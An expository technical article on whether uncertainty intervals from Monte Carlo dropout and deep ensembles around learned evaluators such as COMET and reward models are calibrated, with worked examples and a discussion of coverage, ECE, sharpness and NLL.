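# Uncertainty intervals for learned evaluators: are Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles calibrated?

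## What does an interval around an evaluator's score claim?

A learned evaluator is a model trained on human judgements to score the output of other models. Translation researchers use learned evaluators to compare translation systems without paying people to read every sentence, and developers of language models use them to score answers during training. Most of these evaluators return one number per output, with no indication of how far it may be from the score a person would give. An uncertainty interval adds a range and a confidence level, such as 62 to 78 out of 100 at 90% confidence. Two widely used methods, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, obtain the range by running several versions of the evaluator on the same input and measuring how much their scores differ. The intervals are calibrated if the 90% intervals contain the human score about 90% of the time, the 50% intervals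 about half of the time, and so on. However, "the human score" can mean several things, and each requires a different interval width.

### Translation metrics and reward models

Much of the direct evidence on such intervals concerns COMET, a metric for machine translation. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes the source sentence, the machine's translation and a human reference translation. A multilingual language model converts each text into a vector. The network multiplies and subtracts these vectors element by element to bring out how the translation differs from the other two texts, and a small final network turns the result into a single score. Training minimises the mean squared error between that score and the human one. This error is smallest when the prediction equals the average human score for inputs of that kind, so the network learns to estimate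 that average but not the scatter around it.

A reward model does a similar job for a language model's answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which developers often use to train the language model further. To create its training data, a person usually compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then raises the chosen answer's score above the other's. The person doesn't give either answer a number, so unlike an interval around a translation score, an interval around a reward has no human score on the same scale to contain.

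### Where the human scores come from

The simplest human score for translation is direct assessment (DA), in which an annotator rates a translation from 0 to 100. Some annotators are harsher than others, so the organisers of WMT, the annual machine translation conference whose shared tasks supply much of the public data, publish a standardised score beside the raw one, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues explain in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). The standardised score is the raw score minus the annotator's mean, divided by the annotator's standard deviation. A raw score of 70 becomes −1 if the annotator averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, but +0.5 if the annotator averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20. WMT has since moved to other protocols, but *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that DA ratings remain the most abundant training data for neural metrics.

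Multidimensional quality metrics (MQM) base the score on counted errors instead of an overall impression. In Freitag and colleagues' version, professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment (usually a sentence) and give each one a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to pick out individual errors gets 25. One major mistranslation and two minor grammatical errors therefore add up to 7. The final score is the average over the annotators, three in their study. Other researchers flip the sign so that higher means better.

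HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate, measures how much editing a machine translation needs. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) had editors correct a machine's output until it was fluent and had the right meaning. HTER is the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts of word sequences between the output and its corrected version, divided by the average length of the existing reference translations. In the paper's worked example of the underlying edit rate, four edits against a 13-word reference give 31%. The edit rate averaged 49.6% when measured against four existing references and 33.5% against the corrected versions, because a good translation can differ from a reference in wording that needs no correction.

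### Three quantities that an interval could contain

*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a COMET score with an interval. The English source is "She said, 'That's not going to work.'", and one Russian translation means roughly "that's not willing to work". The human DA score for this translation was −0.815 on the standardised scale. Plain COMET gave 0.586, a serious overestimate. The version with uncertainty gave 0.149, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which contains the human score. For a better translation, with a human score of 0.768, the interval was much narrower, from 0.673 to 1.374.

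A range of this kind could describe the rating that one more annotator would give, or the average rating of many annotators, which is closer to what people mean by the quality of the translation. It could also describe the score that the same evaluator would give if it were retrained from a different random start. An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose that an evaluator's score for a translation averages 70 out of 100 over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs. Suppose also that, over translations like this one, the difference between the average rating of many annotators and the evaluator's average score has a standard deviation of 8, and that individual annotators' ratings vary around their common average with a standard deviation of 15. If the errors are normal and independent, their variances add, and a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations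 to either side.

| Quantity to contain | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score after another training run | 3 | 65 to 75 |
| Average rating of many annotators | 8 | 57 to 83 |
| Average rating of three annotators | √(8² + 15²/3) ≈ 11.8 | 51 to 89 |
| One annotator's next rating | √(8² + 15²) = 17 | 42 to 98 |

The interval from 65 to 75 is perfectly calibrated for variation across training runs, but intervals of that width would contain the average rating of many annotators only 46% of the time, and a single annotator's rating 23% of the time.

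Annotators also differ widely in practice. Freitag and colleagues gave six professional translators similar workloads, with equal shares from every system, so their average penalties should have been similar. For English to German, the averages ranged from 15% below the group's mean to 23% above it, and for Chinese to English, from 29% below to 26% above. Agreement on single segments is even weaker. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports Cohen's kappas of 0.208 and 0.230 for two earlier sets of English–German MQM annotations, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), only half of the marked errors overlapped between two rounds of MQM annotation of the same translations.

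Which of these quantities a test uses depends partly on budget. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva and Martins, 2023) measured how often COMET's intervals contain the true score, which it took to be a DA score standardised per annotator, from the WMT 2020 data. In that year's data, Freitag and colleagues counted 0.47 ratings per segment for English–German and 0.86 for Chinese–English after quality control. Many segments had no rating, and those that had one probably had few others. Such a test comes close to the bottom row of the table, while MQM data with three annotators per segment correspond to the row above. More annotators would bring the target nearer to the average of many, but expert time is expensive. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), where three experts independently annotated every segment, the median expert took 14 minutes per segment.

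Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure only the differences between versions of the evaluator, which belong to the top row. Glushkova and colleagues treat those differences as a sample from the distribution of the quality score itself, and how well the intervals work depends on that assumption.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers attribute wrong scores to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as disagreement between annotators. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022) write in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* that it would fall to zero with unlimited training data and a suitable model. Glushkova and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty for translation metrics, two of each kind.

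Aleatoric uncertainty comes most obviously from noisy ratings, but also from poor or scarce references. References can contain errors. In the Chinese–English data of Freitag and colleagues, the two human translations carried average penalties of 3.43 and 3.62 points, against 5.03 for the best machine system. Even a flawless reference is only one of many correct translations. Glushkova and colleagues tested the effect of extra references on English–German translations with three references each. The mean predicted variance fell from 0.825 with one reference picked at random to 0.702 with all three. Some of that drop comes from averaging the scores over the references, but the correlation between predicted and human scores also rose, from 0.402 to 0.455.

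Complex translations and out-of-domain text are sources of epistemic uncertainty. An evaluator may fail to match a correct but far from literal translation to the reference, and score it as if the translation system had made something up. Text is out of domain when the evaluator's training data did not represent its kind, such as when users apply a metric trained on news to talks.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the evaluator is predicting. In the invented example above, the annotators' scatter of 15 points is irreducible for anyone who wants to predict the next rating. That scatter is no longer part of the target if the aim is to predict the average rating of many annotators, although noisy ratings in the training data can still have left errors in the evaluator. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of uncertainty have different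 remedies. Zerva and colleagues suggest removing noisy examples from the training data where aleatoric uncertainty is high, and finding informative new examples where epistemic uncertainty is high. They also point out that the spread from dropout or an ensemble mixes the two kinds, so a user cannot tell from a wide interval which remedy to try.

### One output or a whole system

So far the interval has concerned one translation. Researchers more often want to know how good a translation system is on average, so they score a whole test set and take the mean. An interval for the mean is usually far narrower. The evaluator's error on output *j* is *b* + *e*ⱼ, where *b* is an error common to all outputs of the system and *e*ⱼ is particular to one output, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the particular errors are independent, the error of the mean over *n* outputs is *b* plus a random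 part with standard deviation σ/√*n*. With σ = 8 and 500 outputs, about the number of sentences that evaluators drew for each campaign in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), the random part has a standard deviation of 0.36, and a 90% interval built from it extends 0.6 points to either side. If *b* is 2 points, that interval misses the true mean. Scoring 2,000 outputs would halve the interval's width but would not change *b*.

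Averages of human ratings become more reliable with more ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated by simulation that each system needs 951 MQM ratings for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English before the ranking of systems agrees closely with the ranking from their full data (an expected Kendall correlation of at least 0.9).

In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) found worryingly large shared errors in XCOMET, the metric that had correlated best with human judgements at WMT in 2023. They used 15 Chinese–English systems, with 1,976 scored segments for each and human MQM ratings for 1,177 of those. They fitted one rising curve to the data from all systems together to convert XCOMET scores into MQM points, then compared each system's converted average with its human average. Lan-BridgeMT, which the annotators rated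 best, had a human average of −2.10 (with the sign flipped, so that 0 is perfect) and a converted average of −2.92, an underestimate of 0.82 points. NLLB-Greedy, which they rated worst, had a human average of −6.57 and a converted average of −4.58, an overestimate of 2.0 points that raised it from fifteenth place to twelfth. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average of −5.2 MQM points for Lan-BridgeMT and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy.

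These errors differ from system to system, so they can distort a ranking. Unlike an error shared by every system, they do not cancel when one average is subtracted from another. Von Däniken and colleagues also measured the deviations between random parts of a single system's ratings, and concluded that chance does not explain the pattern. Their data come from one year's shared task, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Even so, an interval for a system's average has to include a term for *b*, and estimating *b* requires human ratings of that system, however many outputs the evaluator scores.

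### What users want the interval for

For single outputs, an interval is mainly useful for deciding which ones a person should check. Glushkova and colleagues propose computing the probability that the true quality lies below a chosen threshold and sending the riskiest translations to a human editor. In their Russian example, the threshold could be zero, the average on the standardised scale. Plain COMET gives the poor translation 0.586, so it would pass. But under the normal distribution they use, its interval from −0.92 to 1.22 implies a probability of about 39% that it is below average. For the better translation, that probability is almost zero. They tested the idea on English–German output, without human references, by trying to find the 2% of segments that MQM annotators had scored worst. For the shortest lists of suspects, ranking by this probability and ranking by the score alone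 found about equally many of the bad segments. For longer lists, ranking by the probability found more.

The other use of the interval is to estimate how bad a translation might be, given what the evaluator can detect. This worst-case estimate is the lower end of the interval, −0.92 for the poor translation and 0.673 for the better one.

Sorting translations for review requires only that the probabilities be in the right order. If every interval were half as wide as it should be, that order would stay the same, and the editor would receive the same translations first. A worst-case estimate requires intervals of the right width. If errors are normal and 95% intervals are half their proper width, the true score falls below the lower end 16% of the time instead of 2.5%.

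## How do Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles turn a score into an interval?

Monte Carlo dropout produces several scores from one trained network by randomly switching off different parts of it, while a deep ensemble combines scores from several separately trained networks. Both methods use the mean as the final score. In their original forms, both account for noise in the data as well as the spread of the scores when estimating uncertainty, but the version that researchers built for COMET leaves out the noise.

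### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop neural networks from fitting their training data too closely. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit outputs a number computed from the previous layer. During training, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, such as 0.1, and selects units afresh for every example, so the network cannot rely on any single unit. After training, developers normally turn dropout off and scale the weights down to compensate for the extra active units. The same input then always gets the same score.

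Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at scoring time:

1. Run the trained network on the input with a random selection of units switched off, and record the score.
2. Repeat with new selections until there are *N* scores.
3. Take the mean of the scores, μ̂, as the prediction.
4. Compute the variance of the scores around μ̂, and add a constant for the noise in the data.

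With *ŷ*ₜ as the score from pass *t*, the predictive variance is

(1/*N*) Σ *ŷ*ₜ² − μ̂² + 1/τ.

The first two terms together are the variance of the *N* scores, and their square root is the spread. The last term, 1/τ, is the noise constant. Suppose that five passes give 66, 70, 71, 73 and 75 out of 100. The mean is 71, the variance 9.2 and the spread 3.0. If single ratings scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 15, then 1/τ is 225 and the total variance is about 234. The 90% interval runs from 46 to 96. Using the spread alone, it would run from 66 to 76.

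Gal and Ghahramani derive τ, the model's precision, from the training settings: τ = *pl*²/(2*n*λ). Here *p* is the probability that a unit stays on, *n* is the number of training examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The length-scale *l* expresses how smooth the researcher expects the function to be. In their benchmark tests, they instead searched for the τ that gave the best likelihood on held-out data. Either way, the noise term is the same for every input.

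Gal and Ghahramani also explain why the differences between passes might measure uncertainty. Many settings of the weights are compatible with the training data, and a Bayesian treatment assigns them probabilities, which form a distribution called the posterior. The prediction is an average over all these settings, and the spread of their individual predictions measures the uncertainty that remains given the data. The posterior can't be computed exactly for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a simpler distribution in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero, as they are under dropout. They show that ordinary training with dropout and a penalty on large weights brings this simpler distribution close to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Each pass then uses weights drawn from an approximate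 posterior. Since training does not change, the method works on any network that already uses dropout. They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but report that ten can give a reasonable estimate.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, question the Bayesian reading of dropout. They argue that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, but developers often choose the dropout rate by hand. In such cases, they find it more plausible to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights. A calculation supports their objection. If the last layer adds up contributions *c*ᵢ from its units, and dropout switches each off with probability *q* and scales up the rest, the variance of the sum is *q*/(1 − *q*) × Σ *c*ᵢ². With the weights held fixed, raising *q* from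 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the standard deviation by 1.5, whatever the data.

Retraining at the new rate can cancel this effect. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and by the end of training the uncertainty was almost the same at both rates. By contrast, Glushkova and colleagues applied dropout to an already trained COMET model and found that the variance depended significantly on the rate. A network can also learn its dropout rates during training. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, did this with a network that predicts how a car bumper deforms. All 25 dropout layers started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143.

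### Deep ensembles

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues begins with a change to the single network. Instead of one number, each network outputs a predicted mean μ(*x*) and a predicted variance σ²(*x*) for the input *x*. Training treats the observed score *y* as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and minimises the negative log-likelihood:

½ log σ²(*x*) + (*y* − μ(*x*))² / (2σ²(*x*)) + constant.

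The fraction penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the logarithm penalises a large predicted variance. If the prediction is 10 points off, the loss without the constant is 6.7 when the network predicts a standard deviation of 3, 2.8 when it predicts 10, and 3.5 when it predicts 30. The average loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the average squared error on inputs of that kind. The network can therefore learn that some inputs get noisier ratings than others, which the single constant 1/τ cannot represent.

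The developer then trains *M* such networks, five by default, on the full training set. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. An older way to make networks differ is to train each on a random sample drawn with replacement, but such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and this method worsened results in the paper's experiments. The paper also describes an optional step that adds slightly altered copies of the training inputs to smooth the predictions. This step made no significant difference on the paper's regression benchmarks.

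For a new input, the ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the *M* normal distributions. Its mean μ\* is the average of the members' means μₘ, and its variance is

σ\*² = (1/*M*) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*².

The mixture's variance equals the average of the predicted variances σₘ² plus the variance of the means μₘ. The first term estimates the noise in the data, and the second measures how much the networks disagree. If five members predict means of 66, 70, 71, 73 and 75 with standard deviations of 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, the noise term is 227 and the disagreement term is 9.2. They add up to a variance of 236.2, or a standard deviation of 15.4. To get an interval, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

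### The version for translation metrics

Glushkova and colleagues call their uncertainty-aware version of the metric UA-COMET. For Monte Carlo dropout, they run COMET 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.1 across the whole network, including the underlying language model. Restricting dropout to the later layers was ineffective, and higher rates didn't improve results. The number of passes mattered little. On English–German data, the correlation between stated uncertainty and error size was 0.200 with 25 passes, 0.206 with 100 and 0.210 with 200. Their five-model ensemble consists of the released COMET model and four new ones that they trained from different random starts.

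In both cases they fit a normal distribution to the scores by taking the mean μ̂ and the spread σ̂. The interval is

μ̂ ± *z* × σ̂,

where *z* depends only on the nominal level. It is 0.67 for 50%, 1.64 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. All the intervals for one translation thus come from the same spread, and an error in the spread affects every level in proportion.

The normal distribution is a simplification. Gal and Ghahramani expected the true predictive distribution under dropout to have many peaks. Glushkova and colleagues plotted the scores of one randomly chosen English–Tamil translation and judged that the normal curve fitted fairly well. They also tried intervals without the normal assumption, for example taking the middle 95% of the 100 scores as the 95% interval. These intervals performed slightly worse overall than the normal ones.

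Five models give too few scores for that alternative, and even their spread is imprecise. If the models' scores are normally distributed, the spread measured from five of them will fall between 35% and 167% of its true value 95% of the time. With 100 dropout passes, the range is 86% to 114%. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by *M* instead of *M* − 1 also makes the spread 11% smaller when *M* is 5.

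UA-COMET's σ̂² keeps the spread from the two original methods but omits the noise term, which is 1/τ in Gal and Ghahramani's method and the average predicted variance in the ensemble's. COMET does not predict a variance, because it has a single output and trains on squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned against using only the spread of such networks, after a test in which the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the observations. Glushkova and colleagues compensated in their experiments by rescaling the variance against held-out human scores. A year later, Zerva and colleagues restored the noise term by giving COMET a second output for the variance. They run this model with dropout and add the average predicted variance to the variance of the scores, as in the ensemble formula.

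### The Russian example in numbers

The formula can also be used to recover the spread from a published interval. For the poor Russian translation, the 95% interval ran from −0.92 to 1.22. Half its width is 1.07, and dividing by 1.96 gives a spread of 0.55. The human score of −0.815 is 1.77 times the spread below the mean of 0.149, so a 90% interval, from −0.75 to 1.05, would not have included it.

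The shift in the mean mattered as much as the width, because an interval of the same width around plain COMET's score of 0.586 would have run from −0.48 to 1.66, well above the human score.

For the better translation, the interval from 0.673 to 1.374 implies a spread of 0.18, a third of the spread for the other translation. Averaging changed the score only slightly, from 1.047 to 1.023. The human score of 0.768 is 1.43 spreads below the mean, so a 90% interval, from 0.73 to 1.32, would also have contained it. The translation with the smaller spread also had the smaller error, 0.26 against 0.96. Users hope for this pattern, but two translations are too few to establish it.

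Glushkova and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled these two intervals, but the example may well show the spread before rescaling. In their English–Russian experiments, the average variance after rescaling was 0.767 with dropout and 0.670 with the ensemble, so a 95% interval based on either average extends at least 1.6 to each side of the mean. Even the "large" interval in the example extends only 1.07. The comparison is rough, because they also standardised the scores again in the experiments.

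### Cheaper ways to make several versions

Training five versions of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so developers of reward models often share most of the network between them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such designs. Each design computes the mean *r* and spread *u* of the rewards across the versions and forms the interval *r* ± β*u*, where the scaling factor β has the same role as *z*.

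These designs leave out the noise term too, but *RewardUQ* explains why. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the answers' rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose A 73% of the time. The formula accounts for the randomness in people's choices and treats the rewards as noise-free, so the interval needs to cover only what the reward model has not learned about the reward. Some other researchers assume that rewards are noisy as well and train the reward model to predict their variance.

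The design with separate output heads uses an unchanged pretrained language model to convert the prompt and answer into a vector. Several small networks, called heads, each compute a reward from that vector. The heads start from different random weights, but because they all receive the same vector, training may lead them to similar rewards. A penalty in the training loss therefore keeps each head near its starting weights. A second penalty keeps the rewards centred on zero. Training on preferences depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so a head that gives them 3 and 1 fits the data as well as one that gives them 13 and 11. Without centring, such offsets would increase the spread across heads even when the heads agree on the differences.

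Low-rank adapters let the versions differ inside the language model as well. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts about 16,000 numbers instead of about a million. Each version has its own adapters throughout the network and its own output layer. The versions can therefore represent the same text differently, whereas separate heads all use the same fixed representation.

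*RewardUQ* applies dropout only just before the last layer. Its dropout design has no separate output for the reward, which depends instead on how much more probable a fine-tuned language model makes the answer than the original model did. At scoring time, the software computes the internal representation of the text once, then repeatedly switches off different random parts of it and recomputes the last step. The spread of the resulting scores therefore excludes uncertainty about how the earlier layers should process the text. Glushkova and colleagues did not get useful results from late dropout in COMET, which suggests that this restriction can matter, although their network and training data were different.

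### What the intervals cost

Dropout needs no extra training but many passes for each score. Ensembles need few passes but several training runs. Sharing parts of the network changes this balance:

| Method | What differs between versions | Training | Scoring one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, all layers | Units switched off | One model | *N* full passes |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | *M* full models | *M* full passes |
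| Separate heads | Small output networks | *M* heads | One full pass, plus *M* heads |
| Low-rank adapters | Adapters and output layers | *M* sets of adapters | *M* full passes |
| Dropout before the last layer | Parts of the last representation switched off | One model | One full pass, plus *N* last steps |

For UA-COMET, one model that predicts DA ratings has 583 million parameters and took about 34 hours to train on a single graphics processor. An ensemble of five therefore holds 2.9 billion parameters and needs about 136 more hours of training than a single model. Models that predict HTER took only about 3.5 hours each. Scoring a test set of 2,000 translations requires 200,000 passes with dropout, at 100 per translation, and 10,000 with the ensemble, at five per translation. Glushkova and colleagues preferred dropout because the ensemble's results were not better by enough to justify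 training and tuning several models. Cutting the passes from 100 to 25 would also reduce dropout's scoring computation by three quarters, with little loss on their English–German data. A company that scores millions of translations a day with a metric it rarely retrains might still choose the ensemble.

Dropout passes can all run at once, as Gal and Ghahramani point out, and ensemble members can train at the same time on different machines. This shortens the wait but not the total computation. Published timings can also mislead. In Chavare's crash study, the dropout model trained in 2.6 hours and ten ensemble members in about 10 hours, but the ensemble ran on a much faster processor, so the true gap was more than fourfold.

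Some of the shared designs save less computation than their names suggest. *RewardUQ* tested separate heads on language models of up to 32 billion parameters, but stopped at 4 billion for low-rank adapters and late dropout because of their computing needs. Adapters have few parameters to train, but each version still has to process the whole text through every layer. Late dropout takes little compute to repeat at scoring time, but this design first requires fine-tuning the language model itself. Separate heads avoid both the repeated full passes and the fine-tuning, but they depend entirely on how well the unchanged language model represents the text.

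## How is the calibration of such intervals measured?

Researchers test intervals against human scores held out of training. The basic check is to count what share of those scores the intervals contain. This share can match the intervals' stated confidence level even when the widths don't indicate which of the evaluator's scores are wrong, so researchers also measure how wide the intervals are and whether the widest ones go with the largest errors. Reward models trained on preferences need different measures.

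### Coverage and expected calibration error

Coverage at a nominal level γ is the share of the *n* test items whose human score *y* lies inside the interval *I*(γ):

coverage(γ) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y*ⱼ ∈ *I*ⱼ(γ)].

The bracket is 1 if the score lies inside the interval and 0 if it does not. With 1,000 independent scores, the measured coverage of perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will usually fall between 88% and 92% because of chance alone. Very bad intervals can also have 90% coverage. For example, a program could give infinitely wide intervals to nine outputs in ten and zero-width intervals to the rest.

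Coverage at one level leaves the other levels unchecked. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap over *M* levels:

ECE = (1/*M*) Σ |coverage(γ_b) − γ_b|.

The translation researchers average the gap over 100 levels, so an ECE of 0.019 means an average gap of 1.9 percentage points. They adapted the measure from *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018), which adds up the squared gaps, so values from the two measures are not comparable.

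Kuleshov and colleagues also counted how many scores fall below each predicted quantile. This one-sided count can reveal errors that are missed by counting the scores inside two-sided intervals. Suppose that an evaluator overestimates scores by 1 point on average, that its errors have a standard deviation of 1, and that its 90% intervals extend 2.28 points to either side. The intervals contain 90% of the human scores, but 10% of the scores lie below the lower end and almost none above the upper end, when each side should have 5%. Anyone who uses the lower end as a worst-case estimate will be wrong twice as often as expected.

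Averaging over levels can also hide a large shortfall at the level a user needs. Suppose the 90% intervals contain only 70% of the scores. The intervals for lower levels are narrower and cannot contain more, so the smallest possible gaps at the levels from 71% to 90% are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 points, which add up to 210 points. If all the other levels are exactly right, averaging over all levels gives an ECE of only 0.021.

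### Easy and hard items

Even perfect coverage at every level does not show that the widths are informative. Suppose that half of the translations are easy to score and half are hard. The evaluator's errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 0.2 on the easy half and 1.0 on the hard half. Both sets of intervals below have 90% coverage overall:

| 90% intervals | Half-width | Coverage, easy half | Coverage, hard half | Average half-width |
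|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for all | 1.28 | about 100% | 80% | 1.28 |
| Width matched to the group | 0.33 and 1.65 | 90% | 90% | 0.99 |

The constant width is far too large for the easy translations and too small for the hard ones, and the two errors cancel in the average. They can cancel at every other level too. At the 50% level, intervals with a constant half-width of about 0.26 contain 80% of the easy scores and 20% of the hard ones. Intervals that do not distinguish easy translations from hard ones can therefore have an ECE of zero.

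Kuleshov and colleagues show how to produce such intervals for any predictor by counting how many held-out errors fall within each distance of the prediction, then using those distances as half-widths for every input. Even a forecaster that ignored its inputs and gave every translation the overall distribution of human scores would produce calibrated intervals, but they would be useless for telling translations apart.

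### The fixed-width baseline

Translation researchers include constant widths in their tests as a baseline. Glushkova and colleagues keep COMET's ordinary score and give every translation a normal distribution with the same variance. They set that variance to the mean squared error on held-out data:

σ²_fixed = (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)².

Zerva and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the WMT 2020 direct assessment data. Averaged over 16 language pairs, ECE was 0.019 for a baseline that gives every score the same uncertainty, 0.016 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.019 for the deep ensemble. For English to Czech, the baseline had the lowest ECE, at 0.005, compared with 0.012 for dropout and 0.010 for the ensemble. Since the baseline does about as well as the other two methods, a low ECE is no evidence that dropout or an ensemble can identify which scores are wrong.

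Intervals can also be poorly calibrated even when their widths contain some information about the size of the errors. Zerva and colleagues repeated the test with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the translation with the reference but does not use the source. The fixed width had an ECE of 0.086, compared with 0.247 for dropout and 0.150 for the ensemble. Yet the dropout spread was more strongly related to the size of the error for BLEURT than for COMET.

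The baseline did much worse in the earlier experiments of Glushkova and colleagues. Over nine language pairs with direct assessment scores, its ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.090, while the ECE of dropout and the ensemble ranged from 0.011 to 0.026. Part of this gap may come from the tuning, because they rescaled the variances of dropout and the ensemble to minimise the ECE but chose the baseline's variance to maximise the likelihood of the human scores.

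In the two-group example, the mean squared error is (0.2² + 1.0²)/2 = 0.52, so the baseline's standard deviation is 0.72. Mixing the two groups produces more very small and very large errors than a normal distribution would, and the baseline's 50% intervals contain 68% of the scores. Its ECE is about 0.12. Lowering the constant standard deviation to about 0.39 minimizes the ECE, at about 0.055. This improves the fit at the middle levels but worsens it at the high ones, and coverage of the 90% intervals falls from 88% to 74%. In real data, Zerva and Martins found that for most methods, 90% intervals tuned this way contained fewer than 70% of the scores.

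### Sharpness

Sharpness describes how narrow the intervals are. Kuleshov and colleagues define it as the mean predicted variance:

sharpness = (1/*n*) Σ σ̂ⱼ².

A lower mean variance means sharper intervals. Zerva and Martins report the average width instead, because some of their methods produce an interval without a variance. The choice of measure affects the comparison. In the two-group example, the matched intervals are on average 23% narrower than the constant width of 1.28, but the mean variance is 0.52 for both the matched standard deviations and the fixed-variance baseline. The mean variances are equal because, when each stated variance equals the average squared error on items of that kind, the stated variances average to the overall mean squared error, which is the baseline's variance by definition.

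A mean variance well below the baseline's can therefore be a warning sign. For English to German, Glushkova and colleagues report a sharpness (mean variance) of 0.845 for the baseline and 0.645 for dropout, and they treat the lower value as better. Both methods' scores had a correlation of 0.576 with the human scores. If their squared errors were also about equal, the dropout variance was about a quarter too small on average.

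Sharp intervals are even less desirable out of domain, because the evaluator will probably make larger errors there and its intervals should widen. If the mean squared error is 0.4 on news and 0.8 on talks, the mean predicted variance should also double. If it stays at 0.4, the intervals on talks will be sharper but too narrow. Zerva and colleagues accordingly prefer low predicted variance on familiar text and high predicted variance on unfamiliar text. However, intervals should widen only as much as errors grow, and checking that requires human scores from the new domain.

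### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) evaluates the whole predicted distribution instead of separate intervals. It is the average of −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability density that the method assigned to the human score. For a normal distribution, this is the training loss of the original deep ensembles, and it is lowest when the predicted widths match the size of the errors. The NLL also depends on the accuracy of the scores, so a more accurate evaluator can get a lower NLL even if its intervals are worse.

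The NLL also responds weakly to moderate errors in interval width. If the errors are normal and the stated standard deviations are 20% too large, the NLL rises by only 0.03. It rises by 0.81 if they are half the correct size. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), a benchmark of calibration measures, found that the NLL changed little when only the stated uncertainty changed.

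The NLL and the ECE can rank methods differently. In the Chinese–English data of Glushkova and colleagues, the fixed-width baseline had the best NLL (1.580, against 1.628 for dropout and 1.591 for the ensemble), but its ECE of 0.059 was almost four times theirs. A few large errors with narrow distributions can dominate the NLL, whereas the ECE counts a value just outside an interval the same as one far outside it.

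The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for pulse-sensor signals, describes an alternative called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With *F* as the predicted cumulative distribution, the score for one item is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1[*t* ≥ *y*])² d*t*.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is zero if the prediction puts all its probability on the human score, and it grows as probability moves away from that score. Both the CRPS and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution. The CRPS penalises distant misses much less than the NLL does.

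### Do the widths follow the errors?

The most direct test is the uncertainty-error correlation, which the translation papers call UPS. This is the Pearson correlation between the size of the error, |*y* − μ̂|, and the spread, σ̂. Multiplying every spread by the same number does not change the correlation, so it cannot show whether the intervals are too narrow. Glushkova and colleagues set it to zero for the fixed-width baseline, whose spread does not vary.

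Even if the predicted standard deviations were exactly right, the correlation would be below 1, because a translation with a large standard deviation can still have a small error by chance. In the two-group example, the best possible correlation is 0.59. If the two standard deviations were 0.8 and 1.0, it would be 0.14. A low correlation can therefore mean that the spread is uninformative, or that the translations hardly differ in difficulty.

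Pooling can distort the correlation too. Zerva and Martins compute it over all language pairs together, while Glushkova and colleagues compute it separately for each pair. If one pair has both larger errors and wider intervals, the pooled correlation will be positive even if interval width is unrelated to error within every pair.

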